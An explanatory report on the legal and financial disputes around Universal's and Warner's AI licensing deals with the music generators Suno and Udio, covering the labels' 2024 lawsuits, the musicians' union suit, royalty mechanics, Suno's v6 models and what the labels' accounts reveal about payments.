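# Musicians' challenge to the record labels' AI licensing deals with Suno and Udio

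## What are musicians, record labels and AI music companies arguing about?

Suno and Udio are online services that generate complete songs, with vocals, lyrics and instruments, from a short written description. In June 2024 the three major record companies, Universal Music Group, Sony Music Entertainment and Warner Music Group, sued both services, accusing them of training their software on the labels' recordings without permission. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with Udio and Suno the following month. Both labels agreed to license music to the services they settled with, while Sony continued its lawsuits. Musicians now want to know how much of the licensing money will reach them.

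Session musicians, whom labels hire by the recording, have gone furthest in challenging the deals. In June 2026 their union, the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), sued Universal and Warner. In its *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026), the AFM accuses the labels of licensing recordings that its members played on without paying those members, and of refusing to tell the union which recordings the deals cover. The labels respond that pay for AI use is a matter for contract negotiations and doesn't belong in a federal lawsuit, according to Houghton's *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (2026). Universal has also defended its AI licences as a way of getting artists and songwriters paid, in a statement that appears in the Miami Herald's *Musicians shortchanged by AI deals with labels, lawsuit alleges*. The wording doesn't make clear whether "artists"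 includes session musicians.

The songwriter Tiffany Red, who founded the 100 Percenters, an advocacy group for music creators, wrote "Replay" for Zendaya while signed to Universal. In Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026), she asks what percentage the song's writer would get if "Replay" were a line item in a settlement. Independent artists are in a different position because no major label negotiates for them. The singer-songwriter Tift Merritt, co-chair of the Artists Rights Alliance, raised that worry in WBUR's *Mass.-based AI song generator startup Suno angered the music industry* (2026), and some independent artists have sued the AI companies.

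Few of these people are asking for AI music to stop. Ron Gubitz, who runs the Music Artists Coalition, told Planet Money "We're not anti-AI", and said that artists could make agreements if they had clarity, consent and compensation. Merritt is less accommodating, and says that AI companies have consumed musicians' work "in order to replace us". Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, says that a company like Suno can succeed only by working with the music industry. There is a fair amount of agreement on licensing in principle, but the parties dispute who gets to sign the licence and who gets paid under it.

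### How the services make a song

Using Suno or Udio takes no musical skill. When reporters visited Suno's office in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in January 2026, Shulman and a research scientist typed in a few words (Afrobeat, flute, drums, 90 beats per minute) and the software returned a rhythm, which they adjusted with editing tools. Suno was founded in 2022 and is valued at $2.45 billion, according to WBUR. Udio, based in New York, was founded a year later and is much smaller, with about 25 employees. In February 2026 Shulman announced that Suno had passed two million paid subscribers, and the company says more than 100 million people have used it, according to Business Report's *From pirate to partner*.

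Some of those users release what they make. Christopher "Topher" Townsend, a rapper in Mississippi, downloaded Suno in October 2025 and within days had created a fictional gospel singer, Solomon Ray. Townsend writes the lyrics with ChatGPT, generates the songs with Suno and sings none of them. Solomon Ray has topped a Billboard chart. "I can see why artists would be afraid," Townsend told reporters, noting that Solomon Ray never gets sick or injured. Music made this way also provides no session work for drummers or backing singers.

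Services like Suno and Udio generate music with a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. Engineers collect recordings, convert the audio into numbers, and pair it with descriptions of features such as genre, tempo and instruments. The training program hides or garbles part of a recording, has the model predict what belongs there, measures the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the next prediction more accurate. After many rounds of this on a large amount of music, the model can generate a whole song from a description alone. This is how generative audio models generally work, but Suno and Udio keep most details of their own systems private.

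To train a model on a recording, a company first has to copy it, whether or not the model later produces a song that sounds like the original. Every recording used in training adjusts the same parameters, so nobody can inspect the finished model and tell how much of a new drum part came from a particular drummer's recordings. That makes it hard to work out what to pay the drummer.

The labels say that both companies scraped the recordings, meaning that automated programs gathered them in bulk from the internet. Suno said in court filings that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable ...". It maintains that the copying was fair use, the US doctrine that allows some use of protected work without permission. The labels have also accused Suno of getting round YouTube's "rolling cipher", a technical barrier to downloading. Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026) reports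 that a Massachusetts federal judge found this accusation plausible enough to go forward.

Individual musicians can be much less certain whether their work was used. Alex Reisner, a journalist at *The Atlantic*, built AI Watchdog, a tool that lets people search for their work in datasets developers have used to train AI, and many artists are still surprised to find it there. Finding a recording in one of these datasets is a useful clue, but it doesn't by itself show that Suno or Udio used it.

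### Who earns from a recorded song

A recorded song has two copyrights. One covers the composition, which is the melody and lyrics, and belongs to the songwriters and their publishers, the companies that license songs and collect money for them. The other covers the sound recording, or master, which is one particular performance of that composition. A record label usually owns or controls the master.

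Aretha Franklin's 1967 recording of "Respect" shows how many people can contribute to a single track. Otis Redding, who had already released a version, wrote the song, so the composition side begins with him and a publisher. Atlantic Records, now part of Warner, released Franklin's recording. Franklin was the featured artist, the performer under whose name the record appeared. Jerry Wexler was the producer, in charge of the session and the record's sound. The drummer was Roger Hawkins, one of a group of session players from Muscle Shoals, Alabama, who worked on many of Atlantic's soul records.

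When a subscriber plays a track like that on Spotify, the service owes money on both copyrights. The larger part goes to the label for the recording, and a smaller part goes to the publisher and songwriter, mostly through collecting organisations. The label credits the featured artist with a royalty from its share, at the rate set in their contract, and a producer often has a small royalty as well. The drummer, as a session musician, normally gets a fee for the session and no royalty from the label, however long the track keeps being played.

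Union musicians can get later payments from funds that the labels finance. Under US law, session musicians and backing singers also share 5% of the recording royalties from satellite and internet radio. Neither arrangement pays a session musician a royalty when someone chooses to play a track they played on through Spotify.

How much a play is worth depends on how many plays there are in total. According to Planet Money, a streaming service sets aside part of its subscription revenue for music and divides it by all the plays on the platform. To use invented numbers, if the pool for recordings is $100 million and listeners play tracks 20 billion times, each play is worth half a cent, and a track with a million plays earns its label $5,000.

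The featured artist may receive none of this money. Labels commonly hold back an artist's royalties until those royalties have covered the advance and other costs, a practice called recoupment. Suppose the artist with the million plays has a 20% royalty and still owes the label $50,000. The artist's $1,000 share reduces the debt to $49,000. The label keeps the full $5,000, and the session guitarist has only the fee the label paid for the recording session.

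A licence to train an AI model doesn't fit this royalty system well. Training a model on a track doesn't involve playing it in the ordinary sense, so there is no play to count and no obvious moment when a royalty is due. Most of the contracts behind a large back catalogue also predate the technology. The label can argue that it may sign because it owns the master, but what it then owes Franklin's heirs, or the people who played behind Franklin, depends on clauses written for other uses. Owning the master also gives the label no rights in Redding's composition, for which an AI company needs a separate licence if it needs one at all.

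### What the labels said in June 2024

On 24 June 2024, the labels sued Suno in federal court in Massachusetts and Uncharted Labs, which runs Udio, in the Southern District of New York. Their trade body, the Recording Industry Association of America, announced both cases in *Copyright Infringement Cases Against AI Music Services Seek to Stop Unlicensed Use* (2024).

The labels limited both complaints to sound recordings and brought no claim over compositions, which left songwriters and publishers outside the case. They also made no claim about the imitation of singers' voices, although they mentioned that some outputs contained recognisable ones. In *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training*, the law firm Manatt read the complaints as a deliberately simple attack on the use of the recordings.

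The labels couldn't see the training data, so they tried to infer it from the outputs. In one test on Suno, they entered a prompt describing 1950s rock and roll, twelve-bar blues, rockabilly and an energetic male singer, and got 29 outputs that they said evoked Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode". On Udio, they used the prompt "my tempting 1964 girl smokey sing hitsville soul pop", which alludes to the Temptations, Smokey Robinson and Motown's studio. Udio produced a song called "Sunshine Melody" that, according to the labels, a listener would instantly recognise as resembling "My Girl". Lewis Silkin's *AI & the music industry* (2024) describes that test and a similar one on Suno, where the prompt named Jerry Lee Lewis and Sun Studio and the result had the rhythm and vocal leaps of "Great Balls of Fire". The labels' other examples included B.B. King's "The Thrill Is Gone", Green Day's "American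 Idiot" and Mariah Carey's "All I Want for Christmas Is You".

In all three of the tests described here, the labels also typed in the original lyrics. *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges to AI Music Suits* reports this, but the AFM's account of the "Johnny B. Goode" test omits it. Because the labels supplied the lyrics, the tests are poor evidence that an ordinary user who asks for rockabilly will get Chuck Berry's music back, but they are much better evidence about training. Lyrics contain no tune, so if the melody and phrasing came back with the words, the model very probably learned them from the recording or something close to it. The labels also found producer tags in Suno's output. These are short audio signatures that some producers put on their tracks, and their presence is hard to explain unless the model was trained on recordings that contained them.

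The labels most needed evidence about training. In US law, copyright in a sound recording covers only the recorded sounds, so a new performance that imitates them doesn't infringe it. A soundalike "Johnny B. Goode" therefore gives a label only a weak claim on its own, but it is useful evidence in a claim that the recording was copied for training. Shulman also focused on training in his response, calling the technology "transformative" and saying it was built to generate new outputs, not to memorise old ones.

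The labels asked for declarations that the companies had infringed, injunctions against further unlicensed training, and damages of $150,000 per recording, the most US law allows for wilful infringement. Their original complaint against Suno covered 560 recordings, for a maximum of $84 million. During discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, the labels learned that Suno had used "millions" of their recordings, and in May 2026 they asked to add 61,026 works to the case. At the same rate, damages for those works could reach about $9.2 billion, nearly four times Suno's valuation. At the ordinary statutory minimum of $750 a work, they would be about $46 million. The larger figure is hard for a start-up's investors to ignore, but the range is too wide for either to be a useful forecast.

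The labels also told the Massachusetts court that Suno's output could "substantially dilute the royalty pools paid out to artists" and risked "overrunning the market for human-made sound recordings", wording they may now regret. Dilution happens when the same streaming pool is divided among more plays. In the earlier example, if listeners add five billion plays of AI-generated tracks to the existing 20 billion and no new subscribers arrive, the label's $5,000 falls to $4,000.

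The streaming service Deezer received almost 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day in April 2026, about 44% of all uploads, and around 90,000 a day by October, roughly half of the total, according to Stenlund (2026), in *Skivbranschen tvingas närma sig AI-musik*. Because the royalty pool is divided by plays, a track that nobody listens to takes no money from anyone. The upload counts therefore show that dilution could happen on a large scale, but not how much has happened.

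The AFM has quoted the labels' own warning against them, which Houghton calls the union's hypocrisy claim. The labels have a partial answer, because their 2024 complaint was about unlicensed use, and a licence brings in money and lets them set conditions. I think the union's point still partly holds, because an AI-generated track on Spotify draws on the pool in the same way whether or not its maker had a licence to train.

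Keeping the output off streaming services altogether would make a difference. Udio blocked downloads after its deal with Universal, which infuriated many of its users, and Suno agreed to restrict downloads.

### Timeline

- 24 June 2024: Universal, Sony and Warner sue Suno in Massachusetts and Udio in New York.
- August 2024: Both companies file their answers in court.
- 22 September 2025: Independent artists bringing a class action against Suno file their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), in which they accuse it of mimicking the sound, style and voices of real artists.
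- 29 October 2025: Universal and Udio announce their settlement.
- 19 November 2025: Warner settles with Udio.
- 25 November 2025: Warner settles with Suno.
- April 2026: A Manhattan federal judge refuses to dismiss a claim against Udio under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, according to Law360's *UMG Recordings, Inc. et al v. Uncharted Labs, Inc. et al*.
- 21 May 2026: The labels still suing Suno ask to add the 61,026 works.
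- 5 June 2026: The AFM sues Universal and Warner in New York, a date that comes from Music Business Worldwide's *Musicians’ union sues UMG and Warner Music*.
- July 2026: Sony and nine affiliated companies open a separate case against Udio with Sony Music Entertainment's *Complaint* (2026).
- August 2026: Universal and Warner ask the court to dismiss the AFM's case. At the end of the month Jason Isbell and three other musicians sue Suno over the alleged imitation of their voices and styles.
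- September 2026: The AFM files its brief against dismissal. In the middle of the month Judge Edgardo Ramos is still considering the motion.
- October 2026: Deezer's count of AI-generated uploads reaches about 90,000 a day.

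## What did the labels agree with Suno and Udio?

Universal, Warner, Suno and Udio have not published their settlement agreements. Outsiders know about the terms only from press releases, notices to users and interviews with executives, who present the deals favorably. Court papers are a better source on how Suno trained its models, because Universal and Sony are still suing Suno, and it has had to answer their accusations on the record.

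Udio has at least five licences with music companies and Suno has at least three. Only the agreements with Universal and Warner ended lawsuits.

| Date | Music company | Service | Ended a lawsuit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Universal | Udio | Yes |
| November 2025 | Warner | Udio | Yes |
| November 2025 | Warner | Suno | Yes |
| January 2026 | Merlin | Udio | No |
| April 2026 | Kobalt | Udio | No |
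| April 2026 | Believe | Udio | No |
| August 2026 | BMG | Suno | No |
| September 2026 | Believe | Suno | No |

### Udio's agreements with Universal and Warner

Universal settled first. In a joint announcement with Udio, Universal Music Group (2025) described a "compensatory legal settlement" and new licences for recorded music and publishing. The publishing licence goes beyond the lawsuit, which covered only recordings. Udio also needs rights to the compositions if its users are going to make new versions of existing songs.

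The two companies promised to launch a subscription service in 2026 where users could customise, stream and share songs on Udio's platform, using models trained on authorised music. Until then, Udio could keep running its existing product as a "walled garden", meaning that users could play songs but not download them. Udio also agreed to add filtering and fingerprinting, which computes a compact signature from a track so that software can recognise it elsewhere.

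Udio stopped letting users download songs the same day. In *A New Era of Music*, Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, called this "a significant sacrifice" and offered subscribers extra credits for generating songs. In exchange, he said, Udio was building tools that would let users make new music in a particular artist's voice and style, rework a favourite song in another genre, or combine several artists in a mashup, with each artist setting permissions.

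Warner's agreement with Udio, made three weeks later, is similar. According to Warner Music Group (2025), it resolves the litigation and covers both recorded music and publishing. Users will be able to make remixes, covers and new songs using the voices and compositions of artists and songwriters who choose to take part. Bloomberg Law's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025) confirms that Warner agreed to drop its claims.

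Udio's Q&A for users has the plainest account of what the labels licensed. Asked whether the labels now owned it, Udio said no, and explained that both had licensed it to use their data to train new models and to collaborate with their artists. So the licences cover training as well as the later use of a singer's voice or a particular song. The announcements promise artists a choice about the use of their voices and songs, and whether a musician can also refuse training is a separate dispute.

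In the same notice, Udio told users that they could still use its v1, v1.5 and v1.5 Allegro models, which all predate the licences. So Universal and Warner, which had sued over unlicensed training, let Udio keep running its old models for a transition period on condition that the songs stayed on its platform. Users can still share a song through a link to Udio's website, where people without an account can hear it, but they can't download a file to upload to Spotify. The labels said Udio would move to a fully licensed service in 2026, but neither announced a date for switching off the old models.

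### Starstruck

Most of what is known about that service comes from a leak. Cherie Hu, the founder of the music-technology research firm Water & Music, obtained a recording of a private webinar that Udio held on 30 April 2026 with Kobalt, a music publisher. Sanchez demonstrated a phone app called Starstruck, for ordinary fans rather than professional musicians. As Hu, in *A scoop on Udio's upcoming app, Starstruck*, describes it, users always have to select a specific artist and song, and the app won't generate generic music with no artist attached. It has four modes:

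- Cover makes a version of an existing song, with the original words and melody, in the style of a different artist.
- Reimagine keeps the lyrics and replaces the music.
- Remix changes the genre or style of an existing recording.
- Create lets users write their own lyrics and pick an artist's voice to sing them, within limits on topic, language and style.

The modes draw on different people's work. If everyone with a say over Aretha Franklin's "Respect" agreed to take part, a reggae Remix would start from the 1967 recording, which includes Roger Hawkins's drumming. A Cover in another singer's style would need Otis Redding's composition and that singer's participation, but not necessarily anything Hawkins played. Reimagine would keep only Redding's words, and Create might use nothing from the song except Franklin's voice. In the three modes other than Remix, the user may never select a session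 musician's performance, even if that musician's recordings helped train the model that supplies the new drums.

This affects pay because Starstruck can attribute and charge for only the music a user selects. A Kobalt member asked whether Udio could also identify works in the training data that had influenced a song. Hu summarises Sanchez's answer as essentially no, and possibly never with the way current models work.

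Fans won't own the recordings they make. Sanchez said that each recording would belong to the participating artist's rights holder, which could be a label, a publisher or the artist. Fans pay a subscription to create and listen inside the app, and the two subscription levels have different limits on the number of songs.

Officially, nothing made on Starstruck can leave the platform. Udio plans to encrypt the audio stream, put an inaudible watermark in every song, and give distributors and streaming services fingerprints so they can block matching uploads. The fingerprints work only if those companies check for them. Music Business Worldwide's *Udio's licensed AI music app will be called Starstruck* quotes Sanchez defending the closed design as necessary for most artists and rights holders "to be comfortable" with the technology.

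Starstruck doesn't appear to have launched by early December 2026, although Sanchez spoke in April of a release later in the year. On 10 September, ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026) described Universal's service with Udio as still in development. Robert Kyncl, Warner's chief executive, also listed Udio among the partners with products still to come in a September staff note, which appears in Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters*. Both labels had promised a 2026 launch.

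Universal has also arranged for other companies to build similar services. In May 2026 it agreed with Spotify to let Premium subscribers make AI covers and remixes for an extra charge. Its deal with ElevenLabs, a company best known for synthetic voices, is for another remix service, which will draw only on artists who opt in and has no name or release date yet.

### Warner, Suno and Songkick

Warner's settlement with Suno, on 25 November 2025, left Suno with a more open service than Udio's. Suno could still generate songs from a general description with no named artist involved, which Udio intends to leave out of Starstruck. Warner Music Group (2025) announced that Suno would launch licensed models in 2026 and then withdraw its existing ones. Udio's old models had no such explicit deadline.

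The public terms are less clear on compositions. Six days earlier, Warner had said that its Udio agreement covered both recordings and publishing. It did not say this about Suno, but it promised artists and songwriters full control over whether their names, images, voices and compositions appear in new AI-generated music, so the deal must involve Warner's publishing side in some way. Complete Music Update, a trade newsletter, took the wording to mean that Warner would ask for consent only in those cases.

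As part of the deal, Suno also bought Songkick, a service that helps fans find concerts by artists they follow, from Warner. Warner had already disposed of the larger media division that Songkick once belonged to, and Complete Music Update wondered whether Suno wanted the business or had just agreed to take it off Warner's hands. The newsletter thought Songkick could be of some use to Suno, because it holds data on artists' live careers and deals with artists independently of their record labels.

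The sale makes it harder for musicians to work out what the licence was worth. Warner and Suno settled a lawsuit, agreed a licence and arranged the sale of a company at the same time, so even an outsider who knew the total would have to guess how much of it was payment for music.

### Paid and capped downloads

Suno's download limits took effect on 3 September 2026. The company's notice, *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service*, sets them at 20 songs a month for Pro subscribers and 60 for Premier, the more expensive plan. Subscribers can buy more downloads. Premier subscribers who work in Suno Studio, the company's production software, have no limit. Pro downloads were previously unlimited, according to RouteNote, a music distributor.

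Warner announced in November that songs from free accounts would not be downloadable, but Suno later gave free users seven trial downloads for the lifetime of the account, for personal use only. Neither company has published the contract, which would show whether Warner agreed to this.

Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ* says the caps are meant to make it "harder for bad actors to mass-export music". They should hinder someone who exports thousands of songs through one ordinary account, but they are a very loose limit on the total. If all of Suno's roughly two million paying subscribers were on the cheaper plan, they could download 40 million songs a month, or about 1.3 million a day. By comparison, about 90,000 AI-generated tracks from all sources reached Deezer daily in October. Most subscribers presumably download far less than the cap allows and upload even less, so the number of Suno songs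 reaching streaming services could keep growing without anyone exceeding a limit.

Udio's ban on downloads addresses this problem directly, which seems to be a large part of why Universal has settled with Udio but not with Suno. Hu reports that Michael Nash, Universal's chief digital officer, called Suno's lack of interest in a walled garden a "hat-hanger" in the litigation. A few weeks earlier, Paul Sinclair, Suno's head of music, had publicly argued for an open system.

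Closing its service may have greatly reduced Udio's audience. By Hu's count, the top trending songs on Udio get only around 100 plays a month, while Suno's top songs regularly pass 200,000 plays on Suno alone. Hu blames the walled garden. But Udio was always much smaller and has shifted its attention from the website to Starstruck, so the download ban can't explain the whole gap. A royalty on each song that fans create won't bring musicians much if few fans create any, and Hu doubts that people will keep paying to remix songs they can't share on social media.

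### The licences with BMG, Believe and others

Music companies that had not joined the 2024 lawsuits also began signing licences. Udio reached deals with Merlin, which negotiates digital deals for independent labels and distributors, in January 2026 and with Kobalt in April. Suno reached one with BMG, owned by the German media group Bertelsmann, in August. Suno described the BMG agreement as global but did not say, when it announced the resulting models, whether BMG had licensed recordings, compositions or both.

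Believe, a French company that distributes music for artists and labels, has changed its position the most. It owns TuneCore, which musicians without a label use to put their recordings on streaming services. In April 2026 Believe blocked the distribution of music made with Suno, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*. Later that month it confirmed a licence with Udio, whose songs, unlike Suno's, could not be released on Spotify.

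Believe also announced a licence with Suno on 8 September, by which time Suno had capped its downloads and was about to replace the models it had trained without licences. Constantin (2026) reports in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* that artists who work with Believe can choose to take part in new Suno products. Songs made on Suno can also become eligible for distribution through Believe and TuneCore. Axios adds that music from participating Believe and TuneCore artists is going into Suno's models, which suggests that these artists may also be choosing whether their music is used for training.

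The distribution clause is awkward for those artists. A musician who releases songs through TuneCore now competes for streams with Suno songs that TuneCore may also deliver, and both draw on the same royalty pool. Believe gets business from either kind of release. Musicians can keep their recordings out of the new Suno products by declining to take part, but this doesn't keep Suno's songs off streaming services.

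### Suno's v6 models

Suno released its licensed models the next day, 9 September 2026. In *Introducing v6*, Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman (2026), presented three of them. Paying subscribers get the main model, v6, and v6-wild, a less predictable model for people looking for ideas. Everyone can use v6-mini, which is faster. According to Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, the company still blocks requests for a song in the likeness of a known artist.

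The new models are much better suited to detailed work on a song. Users can type an instruction to change one word of the lyrics, or take the vocals from one of their songs and the drums from another. They can also isolate a guitar riff and have Suno build a beat around it. Shulman suggests requests such as "Change the chorus so it's sung by a gospel choir", which a few years ago would have required a producer to hire singers. Constantin says these tools are for people who already make music, who are also the people who employ session musicians.

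Suno said it would retire all its previous models as v6 rolled out, a step it had agreed with Warner. Music Business Worldwide quotes Suno assuring users that they can still play and share every existing song, and use it as the basis for new covers and remixes. Subscribers can also download older songs, within the monthly cap.

Features that pay individual artists have not launched yet. Suno plans remix products that artists can opt into, which Brody calls "phase two" of its partnerships. The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie already lets fans change the lyrics and production of his songs on Suno. The Rundown's *Suno launches v6 with music partners and plans paid fan remixes* (2026) notes that Suno has not set a firm launch date, a price or a formula for paying artists. The music companies, by contrast, have earned revenue from v6 since the day it launched.

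### What did Suno train v6 on?

Brody said Suno trained v6 "entirely from scratch" and on different data from the earlier models. In Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026), he describes that data as a mixture of licensed music, user data and the team's accumulated learning. He also said it "doesn't include data from" Universal or Sony.

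Brody gave Axios a narrower account, in which the licensed music at launch was Warner's, with BMG's and Believe's added afterwards. This fits the dates, since Suno had announced the Believe licence only the day before. Musicians can therefore infer very little from the phrase "developed with" three music companies about whose recordings were in the first version. Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models* reports that Brody declined to explain how the models work in detail when asked. Constantin likewise found no information about which catalogues Suno had used or how much music they contained.

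Brody's assurance is harder to interpret because a Warner recording can be a performance of a song that Universal's or Sony's publishing arm controls, in whole or in part. Leaving out Universal's and Sony's recordings would therefore not leave out all of their songs.

Universal and Sony filed a new lawsuit nine days after the launch. They argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music, according to Campbell's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026). Begeek's French report, *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026), describes this as indirect reuse of unauthorised music. Suno disputes the allegation and, according to Begeek, says it trained v6 on licensed content, its users' creations and its own work.

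The reference to users' creations is broader than the description Suno had given Music Business Worldwide. Suno had said that "user data" meant preference data and excluded audio that users had uploaded. Suno generates two versions of a song for each request, records which one the user prefers, and uses many such choices to learn what people enjoy.

Preference training could be one indirect route from unlicensed recordings to v6. It generally requires the two songs as well as the user's choice between them, because the program has to learn which features of the audio made the user prefer one. For choices that users made before September 2026, both songs would have come from Suno's older models. If Suno used those songs, v6 learned partly from the output of models trained on the labels' recordings, even if its own training data included no files from Universal or Sony. Brody told Axios that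 v6 incorporates technical and preference learning from the earlier models, which is consistent with Suno having used those songs but doesn't establish that it did.

Suno's statement and the labels' allegation could therefore both be accurate, but it is less certain that the labels could win on that basis. The copyright in a recording doesn't cover imitations, so training on an imitation is a weaker ground for complaint than copying the original. The labels would have a much stronger case if they found their own recordings in the v6 training data, or recognisable pieces of them in the songs that Suno used.

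Suno's earlier training is much better documented than that of v6, for which the public has only Brody's interviews and the labels' accusation. In its September answer in the original lawsuit, Suno admitted that it had obtained audio from YouTube for training with YT-DLP, a free downloading program. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026) reports that Suno repeated the admission on 20 October in its answer to the new lawsuit and again pleaded fair use. These admissions concern how Suno built its models over the years.

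The second lawsuit is also mostly about the older training. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), a summary based on the complaint, focuses on 60,202 recordings that the labels could identify only because Suno had to give them access to its training data. It does not mention v6. Judge F. Dennis Saylor had refused in August to let the labels expand the original case, and suggested a separate suit. A similar inspection of v6's training data is probably the only way to resolve the argument over v6. That is more likely to happen in the new case, because the deadline for gathering facts in the old one fell three weeks after v6 came out.

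### Which labels have not settled?

Warner is the only major label that has settled with both services. Universal has settled with Udio but is still suing Suno, and Sony has settled with neither. *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) described Universal and Sony in September as the two majors still without a Suno deal, and both cases against Suno were still active when Suno filed its answer in October.

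Sony is still pursuing its part of the 2024 lawsuit against Udio and filed another in July 2026. Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reports that Sony filed the second New York suit, over thousands of recordings, after the court refused to let it expand the first. Udio is therefore preparing a licensed service without Sony's catalogue, while Suno has already launched one without Sony's or Universal's.

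## How much money is involved, and what is being kept secret?

Neither Suno nor Udio has published what it pays any music company. Warner settled with both for undisclosed sums, according to SiliconANGLE's *Warner Music inks Suno deal amid cooling tensions over AI-generated music* (2025), and Universal and Udio gave no figure when they announced their settlement. Outsiders have to rely on Suno's revenue, a few lines in the labels' accounts and loosely worded promises to share the money.

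### What might the labels be receiving?

An AI company can pay a label for past copying, for permission to train, or for what its customers do afterwards. One contract can combine several of these payments.

| Type of payment | What it pays for | Public evidence for Suno | Public evidence for Udio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Copying that has already happened | Warner settled for an undisclosed sum | Universal reported a payment that very probably came from Udio |
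| Training fee | Permission to train new models | Warner granted a licence, but nobody has confirmed a separate fee | Universal and Warner granted licences, but nobody has confirmed a separate fee |
| Revenue share | A percentage of subscription income | Suno and Warner both confirm it | None |
| Payment per use | A user's choice of a particular song or voice | None; the remix products have not launched | None; Starstruck has not launched |
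| Equity | Shares in the AI company | Nothing reliable | None |

Of the possible payments to rights holders, a share of Suno's revenue has the best evidence. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, told Axios that its agreements include revenue sharing, but declined to give the terms. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, had already told shareholders in a March 2026 letter that the deal had "variable economics, enabling us to grow as our partners do". UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment quote the letter in a court filing, *Plaintiffs' Objection to the Magistrate Judge's April 6, 2026 Discovery Ruling* (2026).

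It is unclear whether Warner also receives a separate fee for training. It may have given permission to train in return for the revenue share alone. Universal and Sony don't know either, and their filing refers to "any go-forward licensing fee" that the contract might include.

Payments for each use won't start until the products launch. Ali Gatie, a singer who already lets fans rework his songs on Suno, told Axios that this kind of listening would be a great benefit for artists "if there is a way to monetize it", which suggests he isn't earning much from it yet.

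Equity could be worth more than any of the other payments if Suno keeps growing. Universal owns shares in several listed companies, including Spotify and Tencent Music, and revaluing them added €1.16 billion to its income in 2024 and €283 million in 2025, according to Universal Music Group (2026). Such gains don't come from any particular recording, so an artist whose contract promises a royalty on recordings may have little claim to them.

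It is unknown whether Warner took any shares in Suno. AI Law Wiki's *UMG Recordings Inc v Suno Inc* lists the deal's equity terms as undisclosed, which doesn't establish that there were any. The wiki also reports that Universal and Sony reached an impasse with Suno over fees and equity, but it is weak evidence for such a specific claim.

### How large is Suno's business?

Suno's latest public revenue figure is from February 2026, when it passed $300 million in annual recurring revenue. Companies usually calculate this by multiplying the current month's subscription income by twelve, so it reflects the rate of sales at that time, not actual revenue over a year. Suno had two million paying subscribers, so the figure works out to about $150 per subscriber per year, or $12.50 a month.

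Investors now value Suno at more than twice what they did in late 2025. The company raised $250 million at a valuation of $2.45 billion in November 2025, the week before it settled with Warner. In June 2026 it raised more than $400 million at $5.4 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*. The maximum damages Suno could face, about $9 billion, are now about 1.7 times its valuation, down from nearly four times.

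Suno can't spend its valuation, which is the price investors put on the whole company. The about $650 million it raised in those two rounds is a better guide to the cash it could offer in a settlement, although it has presumably spent some of that.

There don't appear to be comparable figures for Udio, which probably has far less subscription income to share.

A German court ruled on 31 July 2026 that Suno had infringed copyright and must disclose the revenue it made from the infringement, according to Claims Journal's *German Court Rules AI Music Firm Suno Broke Copyright Rules* (2026). Such disclosures normally go to whoever brought the case, so the public may never see the figures.

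### What do the labels' accounts show?

The clearest evidence of a payment is in Universal's accounts. In the last three months of 2025, its recorded-music division took in €516 million of "License and other revenue", a category that covers live events as well as licensing. Universal attributes the category's growth to live income, primarily in Japan, and to "a compensatory payment" under a licensing agreement with an AI music platform. It doesn't name the platform, but Udio settled with Universal that quarter, and Universal described that settlement as "compensatory" at the time.

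The same results give a rough upper limit on the AI payment. Universal reports that the category grew by 26.8%, excluding currency effects and the previous year's legal settlements, which works out at about €109 million. Some of that growth came from the Japanese events, which Universal mentions first. Unless another part of the category shrank, the AI payment must have been smaller than €109 million, possibly much smaller.

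Universal also recorded €45 million that quarter from the "resolution of a confidential legal matter". This is almost certainly separate from the Udio money, because Universal booked it under downloads and other digital revenue and the AI payment under licensing. Universal lists the €45 million among the one-off items that distort comparisons with other years, but not the AI payment. The AI payment may have been too small to matter, or Universal may regard it as ordinary licensing income.

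No similar payment stands out in Universal's more recent results. Its licensing category grew by 34.9% in the second quarter of 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music Group generated $3.83bn in Q2* quotes Universal attributing this to audiovisual and live income, along with "healthy licensing revenue growth". That last item could include income from an AI licence, but it could also refer to many other sources.

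Warner discloses even less. It settled with Suno and Udio in the quarter that ended in December 2025, when its revenue was $1.84 billion. Warner reported that income from copyright infringement settlements rose by $2 million in its recordings business and by $3 million in publishing, but didn't say who had paid. These are increases on the previous year, so total settlement income could be higher. Warner may also have spread the AI money over later quarters, or included it in the "higher licensing activity" it mentions in the same release.

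Two other items in that release can't be firmly tied to the Suno and Udio deals. Warner received a $12 million "digital revenue settlement", which it counted as subscription streaming income, so the money more likely came from a streaming service than from Suno or Udio. It also recorded a $5 million net loss on selling businesses in the quarter when it agreed to sell Songkick to Suno. Warner didn't name the businesses, and even if Songkick was one of them, the loss wouldn't show what Suno paid.

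Warner's results for the financial year that ended on 30 September 2026 reveal little about Suno's licensed models. Suno launched v6 in September, so the results include less than a month of its sales. Warner published its results for the October to December quarter in February 2026. If it keeps to that schedule, its first results covering a full quarter of v6 will come in February 2027.

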